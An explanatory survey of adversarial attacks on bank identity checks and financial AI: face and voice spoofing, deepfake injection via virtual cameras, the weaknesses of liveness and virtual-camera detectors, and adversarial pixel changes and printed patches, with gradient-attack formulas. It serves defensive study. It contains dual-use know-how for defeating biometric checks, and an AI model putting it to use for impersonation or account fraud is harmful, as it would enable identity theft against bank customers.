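# Adversarial attacks on biometric and financial AI systems, and the institutional measures proposed against them

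## How biometric checks and automated financial decisions work, and what counts as an attack on them

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong decision or reveal secret information. These systems learn their rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Banks use them to recognise customers by face, estimate whether a borrower will repay, and stop fraudulent card payments. Attackers may want to open an account in someone else's name, get a loan they would otherwise be refused, or buy something with a stolen card. Some defences are technical, such as checking that the face before the camera belongs to a living person. Others are institutional, including testing standards, bank supervision, rules on who bears a loss, and duties to report attacks.

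Biometrics is the automated recognition of people by bodily or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, voice, fingerprint or typing rhythm. A face recogniser and a credit model both take in data, compute a number and compare it with a threshold. A customer who opens an account by phone, applies for a loan and then pays by card goes through this process at least five times.

### Opening an account by phone

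To open an account, the customer photographs a driving licence, types in some details and takes a selfie or a short video. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for government services and not for banks, sets out a typical sequence. The provider collects the document and details such as name, date of birth and a government number. It then checks that the document is genuine and that the details match reliable records. Finally, it checks that the document belongs to the applicant, sends a notice to a confirmed address and opens the account.

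To check the licence, the software examines a picture of it for signs of forgery and compares any barcode data with the printed text. NIST allows an automated check to accept up to one forged document in ten and to reject up to one genuine document in ten. Some commercial products failed to meet those limits when the US Department of Homeland Security tested several in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, a February 2026 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that one product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forged ones, while another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries.

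Next comes the face. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, turns each face image into a template: a list of numbers, often several hundred long. During training, developers adjust the network until two photos of one person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. The software makes one template from the selfie and one from the portrait on the licence, then computes a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

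s = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The score s is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. If s reaches the threshold t, the software reports a match.

Light, angle, age and camera change a template, so two photos of the same person never score exactly 1. The threshold t must therefore be below 1, which allows errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising t lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. NIST measures the false match rate by running a recogniser on many pairs of photos of different people and dividing the number of scores at or above t by the number of pairs.

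NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or lower for opening an account. Good cameras and cooperative subjects make much stricter thresholds possible. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm from the company Iris ID wrongly rejected about 1.1% of genuine pairs in its best category at a false match rate of 1 in a million. The algorithm ranked only slightly above the middle of a field of more than 350.

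A printed photo of the customer also resembles the portrait on the licence, so a good match score is not enough to verify the customer. Liveness detection is meant to check that the sample comes from a living person present at the time of capture. The software searches the image or video for traces of paper, screens or masks and computes a separate score with its own threshold. Active products require the customer to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones do not. Both kinds can accept an attack or reject a genuine user.

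Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* summarised results from the same government test series in March 2026, covering six active and twelve passive products. Eight of the passive products met the test's limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one of the twelve also met the limit for accepting attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users. These rates apply to the fakes the testers used, and a new kind of fake can be accepted more often.

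An impostor who holds someone else's genuine licence has to get past both the liveness check and the face match. An impostor who forges a licence with their own portrait can pass both using their own face, so only the document check and the comparison with outside records can stop them. The security of the whole process may therefore depend on its weakest check.

### One-to-one, one-to-many and repeated tries

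Comparing a selfie with one licence is one-to-one verification, which checks whether the applicant is who they claim to be. The bank may also run a one-to-many search, comparing the new template with every template on file, to find out whether the applicant already has an account under another name.

If a bank searches a million templates for duplicates and keeps the threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, each search will return about 100 wrong hits. NIST allows a wrong hit in no more than 1 search in 1,000. With a million templates, that requires a false match rate of roughly one in a billion per comparison, if the comparisons are independent. The bank must therefore raise the threshold, which makes the search miss more true duplicates. NIST also forbids a provider to turn an applicant away on a search result alone. A person must review the hit first, since it may be the applicant's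 twin.

Repeated tries add up in a similar way. Once the account is open, the customer may log in by face. For logins NIST again requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and it lets a system permit up to 50 failed attempts in a row, or 100 if it has adequate liveness detection, before it must switch the biometric off. The chance that a stranger fails once is 0.9999. The chance that at least one of 30 independent tries succeeds is

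1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

With 100 tries, an attacker has about a 1% chance of success. That is a small risk for a single account, but an attacker who tried each of a million accounts once could expect about 100 successes.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. One stranger who shows the same face to the same account 30 times gets nearly the same score each time, so the later tries add little. Tries by 30 different strangers, or against 30 different accounts, come closer to being independent. The rate also describes zero-effort impostors, people who present their own face and do nothing to resemble the victim. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median product's false match rate rose elevenfold when Homeland Security's testers compared people of similar demographic background. If a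 rate of 1 in 10,000 rose by that factor, the chance that at least one of 30 independent tries succeeds would be about 3.2%. An attacker can therefore exceed the published error rate by choosing victims of similar demographic background, without altering any image.

### Applying for a loan

The lender's software receives what the applicant states, such as income, employer and rent, and what others report, such as existing debts and past repayments. From these it estimates p, the probability that the applicant will default. In logistic regression, a simple and standard method, the model multiplies each item by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and computes p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

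The threshold depends on what the lender stands to gain and lose. In an invented example, a lender earns $800 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 800 is greater than p × 6,000, which means p must be below about 11.8%. An applicant with an estimated risk of 11% gets the loan and one with 13% does not. Real lenders add further rules, such as affordability limits, and send some cases to staff. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, nevertheless describes long chains in which a model's output triggers a credit approval or a blocked payment with little human oversight.

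Some items are easier to falsify than others. An item that the attacker can choose or misstate is a controllable feature. Stated income is controllable, at least until the lender asks for proof. Ten years of repayments on file at a credit bureau are much harder to change.

### Paying by card

*Fraud scores explained*, from Stripe, a company that processes payments for merchants, describes how software usually checks a card payment for fraud. The software gathers data about the payment, the customer, the device and the context, and compares them with patterns in past honest and fraudulent payments. A location that does not fit counts for more than a minor irregularity. The model immediately returns one score, and the business approves the payment, blocks it or holds it for review. In an example from Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a payment scores 92, which puts it in the highest risk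 level. Stripe blocks such payments by default, so it never reaches the card network. Merchants can change Stripe's threshold.

Setting the fraud threshold too strictly blocks too many honest payments. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a model catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest payments. It blocks 90 frauds and 999 honest purchases, or about eleven honest purchases for each fraud. Because honest payments so outnumber fraudulent ones, a tolerable threshold always lets some fraud through, and an attacker only has to keep a payment's fraud score below it.

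### What makes it an attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by when the attack occurs. In this taxonomy, an attacker may aim to cause a wrong decision in their own favour (an integrity violation), obtain secret information about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise), or disrupt the service for other users (an attack on availability).

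In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few criminals know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Attackers in finance often fall between the two. For example, a loan applicant knows what information the lender's form asks for but not how the model weighs it.

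An attacker may have access to the training data, the model itself, its source code, the inputs, or only the query channel that any customer uses. An attacker who gets a score back from each query can see whether each small change helped, but learns far less from a bare yes or no. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST's cap of 50 or 100 failed logins is well below that, but an attacker can also practise on a substitute model, since an input that works against one model often works against another.

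Timing separates the main families of attack:

- **Evasion** changes the input to a finished model so that it gives the answer the attacker wants. The impostor at the camera and the thief who makes a stolen card's payment look ordinary both do this.
- **Poisoning** corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns. A fraud model that learns from past payments will learn the wrong lesson if enough of them carry false labels.
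- **Model extraction** builds a copy of a finished model from its answers to queries. It brings in no money by itself, but the copy gives the attacker something to study and to rehearse evasion on.

### Four cases at the border

An attacker who holds a photo of the victim up to a camera is deliberately giving a finished model a false input. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and uses the same camera as every customer. This is evasion, known in biometrics as a presentation attack, which means showing a fake to the genuine sensor. Researchers usually reserve the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has altered by calculation or search, often too slightly for a person to notice, so a photo of the victim does not qualify. But Vassilev and colleagues count masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, which fraudsters showed to the identity-checking company ID.me, as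 real-world evasion. The broader usage is more sensible because the bank loses the same money whether or not the attacker calculated the input.

*A borrower who overstates income* to change the decision also commits evasion under the definition, though this case fits least well of the four. The model works as its developers intended, but on a false number, and the same lie might have worked on a human loan officer. Vassilev and colleagues describe their field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and a plain lie hardly does that. A borrower who tries several incomes to find the lowest one that wins approval comes closer. In practice, the lie counts as an attack because it leads the lender's system to approve a loan it would have refused on the true facts. By the same test, paying off a credit card before applying is not an attack, even if the borrower's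 only motive is a better score.

When a cloned voice deceives a bank employee, the attacker uses AI but a person makes the wrong decision, so it is fraud and not an adversarial attack. Playing the same recording to software that recognises customers by voice is an adversarial attack. NIST does not allow voice comparison for logins.

When a thief logs in with a stolen password, the software correctly finds that it matches the record. No learned model has made a mistake, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such traditional attacks to ordinary cybersecurity. But if the bank also scores each login's risk by device and location, and the thief imitates the customer's phone to keep that score low, the imitation counts as evasion, even though the password theft is still ordinary crime.

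### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

As the cloned voice shows, whether an attacker uses AI is a separate question from whether the target is an AI system. An attacker can defeat a face recogniser with a printed photo, without using AI, while a deepfake video call to an accountant uses AI to deceive a person. Some official and industry documents make a similar distinction. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until January 2026, treats protecting AI systems and defending against AI-enabled attacks as separate tasks. *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI*, from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information about threats, lists the use of AI against people, processes and technology separately from attacks on AI-based products. These two categories overlap, since "technology" can include a bank's own models.

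Biometric checks and automated financial decisions overlap most in remote identity checks. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera or microphone and feeds false data into the system behind it. NIST notes that forged video can reach either a server that runs the face comparison or the workstation of an employee who conducts the check by video call. The attacker may use the same file in both cases. If the video reaches the server, the bank can respond with a better detector or a different threshold. A stricter face recognition threshold does not help at the workstation, where the bank has to rely on the employee's training, tools that flag forged video, and a procedure that does not depend solely on the employee's visual judgement.

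## Fake faces and voices shown to the sensor or fed in behind it

An attacker can show a false face to the camera in a bank's identity check, which is a presentation attack, or feed the same face in behind the camera, which is an injection attack. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, makes the same distinction. Holding a forged licence up to the phone is a presentation attack, and replacing the photo of the licence with an edited image file is an injection attack.

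Many liveness checks look for traces of a physical fake, which an injected video can lack. When a camera films a screen, the screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's grid and leaves faint bands in the picture. Glass reflects lamps, paper lacks the sheen of skin, and a mask has edges. If the attacker injects an earlier camera recording of the real customer, every frame shows a living face, and a detector that looks for screens, paper and masks correctly finds none.

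Age checks on adult websites give a rough measure of the difference. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested ten European providers whose software estimates a visitor's age from a selfie. Showing a face on a second screen got past five of them, while feeding in a synthetic camera stream got past nine. The paper links the lower figure to the wide use of screen detection, although three providers did not seem to detect any of the fakes shown on a screen. The figures for banks could be quite different, because a bank also compares the face with a licence, while an age check accepts any face that looks old enough.

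### The same face swap by two routes

In a face swap, software replaces one person's face with another's in each frame of a video and keeps the first person's movements. An attacker who plays the result on a laptop and points a phone's camera at the screen commits a presentation attack. Sending the same video through a virtual camera is an injection attack. A virtual camera is a program that appears to other software as an ordinary camera but supplies video from a file or another program. Many people use one for legitimate purposes, such as changing their background in video calls.

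*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a live version of the injected swap. A real camera films the attacker, software puts the victim's face over the attacker's, and a virtual camera passes the result to the bank. If the bank asks the attacker to turn their head, the false face turns too. The swap may still leave errors, for instance where a hand crosses the face, and a detector trained on such errors could catch it whether the video is injected or shown to the camera on a screen. Filming a screen can blur those errors, but it also leaves traces of the screen in the video.

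### A cloned voice on the phone

Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. An attacker might use a clone to call a bank that recognises callers by voice. This is a presentation attack if the attacker plays the clone through a loudspeaker into the phone's microphone, which is the sensor, and an injection attack if they route the audio from a computer straight into the call.

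The bank may be unable to tell whether a fake voice was played into the caller's microphone or fed in behind it, because it receives only sound from the telephone network and cannot inspect the microphone as its own app could. A traditional phone line also carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the fine detail that could reveal a loudspeaker or synthetic speech.

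Liveness checks for voices resemble those for faces. Software can check the call for the sound of a loudspeaker in a room or for flaws typical of synthetic speech, and the bank can ask the caller to repeat a random phrase. The phrase stops an attacker who has only a recording, but not one with software that speaks typed text. A bank that still relies on voices needs a second proof of identity from outside the call, such as a confirmation in its app.

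### Why "deepfake" does not name a route

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) defines a deepfake as synthetic audio or visual media, made by machine learning, that convincingly imitates real people. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, counts face swaps and digital avatars as deepfakes but usually puts wholly invented faces in a separate class. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), a review of definitions in research papers, lists some that require replacing one person's identity with another's and others that cover AI-made content in general. These definitions concern how someone made the sample and sometimes why, so a bank that knows only that it faced a deepfake cannot tell whether to improve its detection of screens held up to the camera or start looking for virtual cameras. The word does not necessarily imply an attack on a biometric check, since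 FS-ISAC's *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* also covers false information meant to move markets.

In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud. According to *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026), they want to give the industry a common language for describing selfie fraud. Persona says the taxonomy comes with a dataset and matches the attacks the company sees every day.

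Persona's figures for early 2026 show why the making of a sample and its route need separate names. Persona (2026) took just over 27 million selfies that had failed its checks for reasons related to fraud, and sorted them by content and by route:

| Route | No AI-made content | AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| Presented to the camera | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injected | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

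About 15% of the AI-made selfies arrived by injection, compared with 13.5% of the others, so whether a selfie was AI-made barely predicted how it arrived in this sample. Videos of real people made up three quarters of the injected material. Persona suggests that attackers who make the effort to inject material may choose real video to avoid AI detectors. Many of the people in these videos recorded them because someone tricked or paid them.

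The table covers only attempts that Persona caught, so it cannot show how often attackers succeeded. The true share of injection could be higher, because any injected video that passed every check is missing. Persona also counted every retry separately, so the percentages cannot show how many attackers there were. It treated each failed selfie as fraud, even where a client had set a strict threshold.

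Persona describes "identity muling", in which a real person willingly completes the check on a fraudster's behalf, with no fake face or voice shown to the sensor or fed in behind it. If that person uses their own face and licence, the liveness and face match results are both correct, but the bank still opens an account that a criminal will control.

### How liveness detection works

In a passive check, the app first finds the face and confirms that it is large enough, sharp and centred. A neural network then scores the selfie by its skin texture, colour, reflections and the area around the face. The network was trained on genuine selfies and particular kinds of fake, so a new kind of fake can get through.

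In an active check, the software asks the customer to make randomly chosen movements, such as turning the head left and then blinking, and verifies that the customer makes them in the right order within a few seconds. A printed photo cannot do this, and an old recording, whether shown to the camera or injected behind it, is unlikely to contain the right sequence. Random requests help less when software animates the false face live. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single photograph was enough to generate an animated face that could get past typical commercial liveness checks.

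Depth distinguishes a head from a flat picture. Some phones project a pattern of infrared dots onto the face and calculate distances from how the pattern shifts. With an ordinary camera, the app can prompt the customer to bring the phone closer and check how the proportions of the face change. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the ears are 12 centimetres behind the tip of the nose, a camera 50 centimetres from the nose magnifies the nose 62/50 = 1.24 times as much as the ears. At 25 centimetres the ratio is 37/25 = 1.48. In a photo the nose and ears are equally far from the lens, so their proportions barely change as the phone approaches. But a three-dimensional mask also has depth, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) warns that more advanced fakes can still defeat depth sensors.

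In a light check, the phone's screen shines a random series of colours on the user's face, and the software checks that the face reflects them in the same order and at the right moments. A rounded cheek reflects the light differently from a sheet of glass. The random series also serves as a one-time code, which a recording made earlier will not contain. Strong sunlight can overwhelm the reflection, so the check may reject an honest customer outdoors.

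### Genuine users whom the checks reject

In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how often passive liveness checks reject genuine users when conditions get worse. In September 2024 they photographed 634 paid volunteers with three phone models. They ran the pictures through nine commercial products, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users.

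The researchers compared three conditions. In the first two, a staff member guided the volunteer and reviewed the picture, once in office light of 600 to 650 lux and once in near-darkness of at most 20 lux. In the third, auto-capture, the volunteer followed only on-screen instructions and the app took the picture automatically. A product met the benchmark if it rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to estimate this rate for a typical product.

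| Condition | Products that met the benchmark | Average share of genuine users rejected | Estimate for a typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 4% | 1.4% |
| Auto-capture | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 14% | 5.4% |

A few bad results, some of them very bad, pull the averages up. One product rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on one phone and 4% on another. A second product rejected 44% of users on one phone even in office light. A bank that tests a product on a single phone model in a bright office could miss both problems.

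Only about half the volunteers took part in the two staff-guided conditions, so each of those percentages is based on roughly 300 pictures per phone. With so few pictures, ten rejected people are enough to fail a product, and one close to 3% could pass or fail by chance. The auto-capture condition also had warmer light from a different direction, and the phones cropped the faces differently, so the absence of staff may not explain the whole increase.

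Howard and colleagues did not test any attacks, so a product that accepted every fake could have earned a perfect score. Their results still matter for security because genuine users far outnumber attackers, and a bank that receives many complaints from them may loosen the threshold. The researchers warn that a looser threshold lets more attacks through, even in good light.

### Detecting a virtual camera

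Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, of the identity-checking company Verigram, developed a check that tests the camera instead of the face. A web page can request a change to a camera's picture size or frame rate. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one makes the change in software, which is often faster. A virtual camera may also report a change that it has not made. In one pair of example sessions, the physical camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one for four of six changes, but only slightly longer for the other two.

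No single response settles the matter, because cameras, browsers and operating systems all behave differently. The researchers therefore trained models on the whole pattern of requests, responses and delays. They used 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attack sessions, and kept a fifth of the data for the final test. A stricter threshold produced a steep rise in rejected customers:

| Virtual cameras accepted | Genuine users rejected |
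|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even the loosest setting rejects about one genuine user in seven, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the false alarm rate as low. If 100 of every 10,000 sessions were attacks, the check would catch 90 of them and flag about 1,445 honest customers, or about 16 for each attack caught.

The last row is also less certain than it looks, because a fifth of the attack data is about 560 sessions, and 0.1% of that is about half a session. The mix of computers may have affected the results too, since 225 of the 234 sessions on the Linux operating system were attacks. The camera's responses depend partly on the operating system, so the model may have learned to recognise Linux as well as virtual cameras. If so, it could mistake genuine Linux users for attackers. However, the researchers report noticeably better results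 after training on a larger dataset.

They recommend setting the check loosely and using it as one layer among several, so that later checks can catch the attacks it misses. This helps the rejected customers only if the bank responds to an alarm with a further check, such as a video call, instead of refusing them.

Attackers can also adapt. The study covers only virtual-camera software, so someone who replaces the video at another point avoids the check. An attacker could also falsify the responses fed to the model. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues think this would probably take more expertise and effort than it is worth, but they list resistance to it as future work. Their judgement may hold for someone making thousands of low-effort attempts, but it is less convincing when the target is a large account, especially since one skilled programmer could sell the method to others. Persona reports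 that it tends to see injection attacks and high-quality AI selfies when the target is valuable.

### Checking the phone and the app

Virtual cameras accounted for 82% of the injection attempts that Persona caught. The rest came from phones on which the attacker had removed the operating system's restrictions. With that level of control, an attacker can replace the video inside the phone without installing a virtual camera.

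A bank can respond with attestation, a check that the phone and the app are genuine. The bank's server sends the phone a random number. The phone returns a statement that contains this number, identifies the app and describes the state of the operating system, signed with a secret key that the attacker should be unable to copy. The server verifies the signature. It can then refuse the session or ask for more proof if someone has altered the app or if the phone is an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. The random number prevents the attacker from reusing an old statement.

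Attestation cannot detect a presentation attack, because an attacker can hold a screen up to a genuine phone. It works best in the bank's own app, since a web page can usually get much less information about the device. Persona therefore suggests requiring customers to take the selfie on a mobile device. A strict rule again has a drawback, because it shuts out honest customers who have modified their phones, have phones too old to provide the proof, or have no smartphone.

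### Comparing the phone's motion with the video

A hand-held phone always moves slightly, and its accelerometer and gyroscope record that movement. The camera image should shift to match, so when the phone turns left, the background should move right. Software can estimate the camera's movement from successive frames and check whether its size and timing match the sensor readings. A video recorded earlier will not match the way the attacker's hand is moving the phone.

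Rantahalvari and colleagues, from the company Candour and the University of Oulu, tested a simpler version of this idea in May 2026. They checked whether the motion readings looked like those of a person taking a selfie, without comparing them with the video. They collected 375 genuine recordings from 30 seated people, who each took part in one session and all used the same phone model. They trained several detectors on genuine recordings only, then set the thresholds to reject about 1% of such recordings.

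The researchers did not inject any video. They used three stand-ins for attacks, and the table gives the results for two of the detectors, called QUANT 3-NN and ROCKAD:

| Test | Recordings | QUANT 3-NN | ROCKAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or stand, facing a photo on another device: accepted | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Phone in the hand, facing another screen: accepted | 11 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| Genuine motion with the capture time shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds: accepted | 18 | 77.8% | 67.8% |
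| Genuine users: rejected | varied | 2.4% | 0% |

Rantahalvari and colleagues weight the three kinds of attack equally to calculate an overall acceptance rate of 32% for QUANT 3-NN, the lowest of any detector. Counting each recording equally raises the rate to 46%, because the detector accepted 16 of 35. The perfect result for the motionless phone is based on six recordings. A detector that misses 30% of these attacks would still catch all six about 12% of the time. The researchers treat the percentages as initial evidence.

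The motion readings also contain some information about who is holding the phone. The best method wrongly accepted 7% of attempts by other people and rejected 1.4% of attempts by the right person. Detectors trained on only ten recordings of their user accepted between 59% and 80% of other people's attempts, depending on the method. A bank has no earlier recordings of someone opening a first account, so it could use this check only at later logins. Customers may then be walking, lying down or holding a new phone, and the study covered none of these situations.

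The hardest attacker to catch is one who replaces the camera feed on a real phone but leaves its motion readings intact. Rantahalvari and colleagues explicitly exclude this attacker, as well as one who falsifies both the feed and the readings. They cite earlier work in which researchers fed false motion data to Android apps without removing the phone's restrictions, though Android has since closed some of those routes. Comparing the motion with the video would help against an old recording injected into a hand-held phone. It would help less against a live face swap, which changes the face but leaves the background moving with the attacker's hand. To catch a face swap, the bank would have to notice the delay that the swapping software adds, or errors in the face.

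## Small alterations that make a recogniser see someone else

An attacker who bypasses the camera and injects an image directly into the software controls every pixel of that image. The attacker can keep their own face and alter the pixels slightly instead of swapping in the victim's face. A person looking at the altered image, called an adversarial example, still sees the attacker, but the software computes a template close to the victim's.

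### Why a small change is enough

Many recognisers work on a face image of 112 by 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 37,632 numbers, nearly all of which have some influence on the template. If the attacker shifts each number very slightly in whichever direction raises the similarity score, the effects add up, whereas those of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out.

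Take an invented recogniser whose templates have only two numbers. The victim's template is (1, 0), the attacker's is (0.28, 0.96) and the threshold is 0.40. The attacker's score is 0.28, so there is no match. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening a pixel by 0.01 moves the first number of the template by 0.00002, up for some pixels and down for others, and leaves the second number alone. The attacker brightens the pixels that raise the first number and darkens the rest, each by 0.01. The first number rises by 10,000 × 0.00002 = 0.2, and the score becomes

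s = 0.48 / √(0.48² + 0.96²) ≈ 0.45,

which is a match, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range. Had the attacker brightened and darkened pixels at random, the first number would typically have moved by about 0.002, and the score would have stayed at 0.28.

### The gradient step

An attacker who has a copy of a real network can calculate how much each pixel matters. The gradient of the score, written ∇s(x), is a list with one entry for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method uses it once:

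x′ = x + ε · sign(∇s(x))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered image and ε is the size of the change to each value. The function "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, discarding its size. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photo of a robin that a network had identified with 98% confidence. One such step, changing each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, made the network misidentify it.

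The gradient is accurate only near x, because the effect of a pixel changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇s(xₖ)))

In this formula, xₖ is the image after k steps and α is the step size. The projection P pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original and keeps every value within the valid brightness range. The word "descent" comes from the usual version, which lowers a quantity instead of raising one.

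Both formulas require white-box access. An attacker without it can calculate the change on a substitute model, or submit many images and infer the direction from the scores.

### Impersonating someone and avoiding recognition

The formulas above raise the score against a victim's template, for impersonation. To avoid recognition, which researchers call dodging, the attacker subtracts the step, which lowers the score against their own template. Dodging is easier because the altered image can match almost any other template, while impersonation requires a close match to a particular one. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested patches against software that finds the same person across several cameras. For dodging, the patches cut the software's average precision from 90% to 0.4%, but they achieved impersonation in only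 27% of cases.

Dodging merely locks the attacker out at a bank's login, but it helps someone who already has an account and wants to get past the one-to-many search for duplicates. A stricter match threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Many researchers set the threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 100, while NIST requires 1 in 10,000. The success rates they report are therefore probably too high for impersonation at a bank that follows NIST, and too low for dodging.

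### From altered pixels to printed glasses

An attacker standing in front of a real camera cannot set pixel values directly. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that digital changes across a whole face succeeded every time, even though they averaged only 1.7 brightness levels. Printing and scanning a pattern, however, introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, enough to obscure such a change.

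They therefore made large changes to a small area, the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6% of the image. They calculated a pattern that worked on many photos of the wearer, varied smoothly and used colours a printer could reproduce. Three of the researchers wore the printed frames indoors under controlled light and avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of images. In six attempts to impersonate a particular person, the success rate ranged from 16% to 100% of images. With a threshold strict enough to keep out nearly all ordinary impostors, two of the six rates fell to zero and the other four ranged from 48% to 100%.

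These attacks required full knowledge of the network. The networks also identified each face as one of 10 or 143 people, which is a different task from comparing a selfie with a licence, so the percentages do not apply to a bank's identity check. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without knowing its internals. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. But the researchers submitted digital images, and they guided their search using the service's three best guesses and confidence scores.

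### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed forehead patch designed to stop face recognisers from identifying the wearer. Designing it required about 10,000 similarity scores from the recogniser ArcFace, but no gradients. When ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, a recogniser not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

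It is odd that the patch worked better on the unfamiliar model. The researchers' digital tests, which compared it with two simpler patches, suggest a reason:

| Patch on the forehead | Avoided recognition by ArcFace | Avoided recognition by FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Calculated pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Covering the forehead with an image of part of someone else's, without computing an adversarial pattern, produced most of the effect on FaceNet. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore reflect FaceNet's sensitivity to a covered forehead. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test any commercial system.

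*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) used a commercial face-recognition camera. A server takes between ten minutes and an hour to calculate a pattern for a particular user, who then displays it on a phone held near the mouth. The camera fails to recognise the user. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern does not have this effect, so covering part of the face cannot be the whole explanation.

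A bank's liveness check might notice a phone or a paper patch, but three-dimensional printed masks with calculated surfaces are harder to catch. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports tests in which such masks got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) points out that recent physical attacks often require fabrication, equipment or a design calculated for one person. These requirements make it expensive to attack thousands of accounts, but less so to attack a single valuable one.

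### Transfer to commercial face services

Networks trained on similar photos for the same task tend to rely on similar features, so a change that moves one network's template may move another's in the same direction. How well a change carries over depends on the attack. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks that alter a face slightly, such as by making it look older or turning it a little. On models other than the one used to calculate the changes, one attack kept 76% of its success rate on one set of photos and 86% on another. The other attack kept 43% and 68%.

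Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*) measured how well altered photos transfer to Amazon's face-comparison service. They reversed a recent method for altering photos to impersonate a chosen person, and prepared the images on their own models. About 30% matched the victim at Amazon's default confidence threshold of 0.80, and 3.4% matched at 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The attacker needed a photo of the victim and suitable substitute models, but no information from Amazon. Amazon's confidence thresholds are not false match rates, so a bank cannot compare them directly with NIST's limit.

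Kim and colleagues' own attack generates a new face instead of altering an existing one. Using scores from 100 queries, it had a success rate of 67% to 99% at the default threshold and up to 41% at a threshold of 0.99. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), which also exploits the structure of templates, reports success rates of up to 63.5% under high-security thresholds. The paper also repeats an older attack on Amazon's service, with different results from those originally published, and suggests that Amazon had replaced its model in the meantime. A published success rate may therefore be outdated once the provider updates its software.

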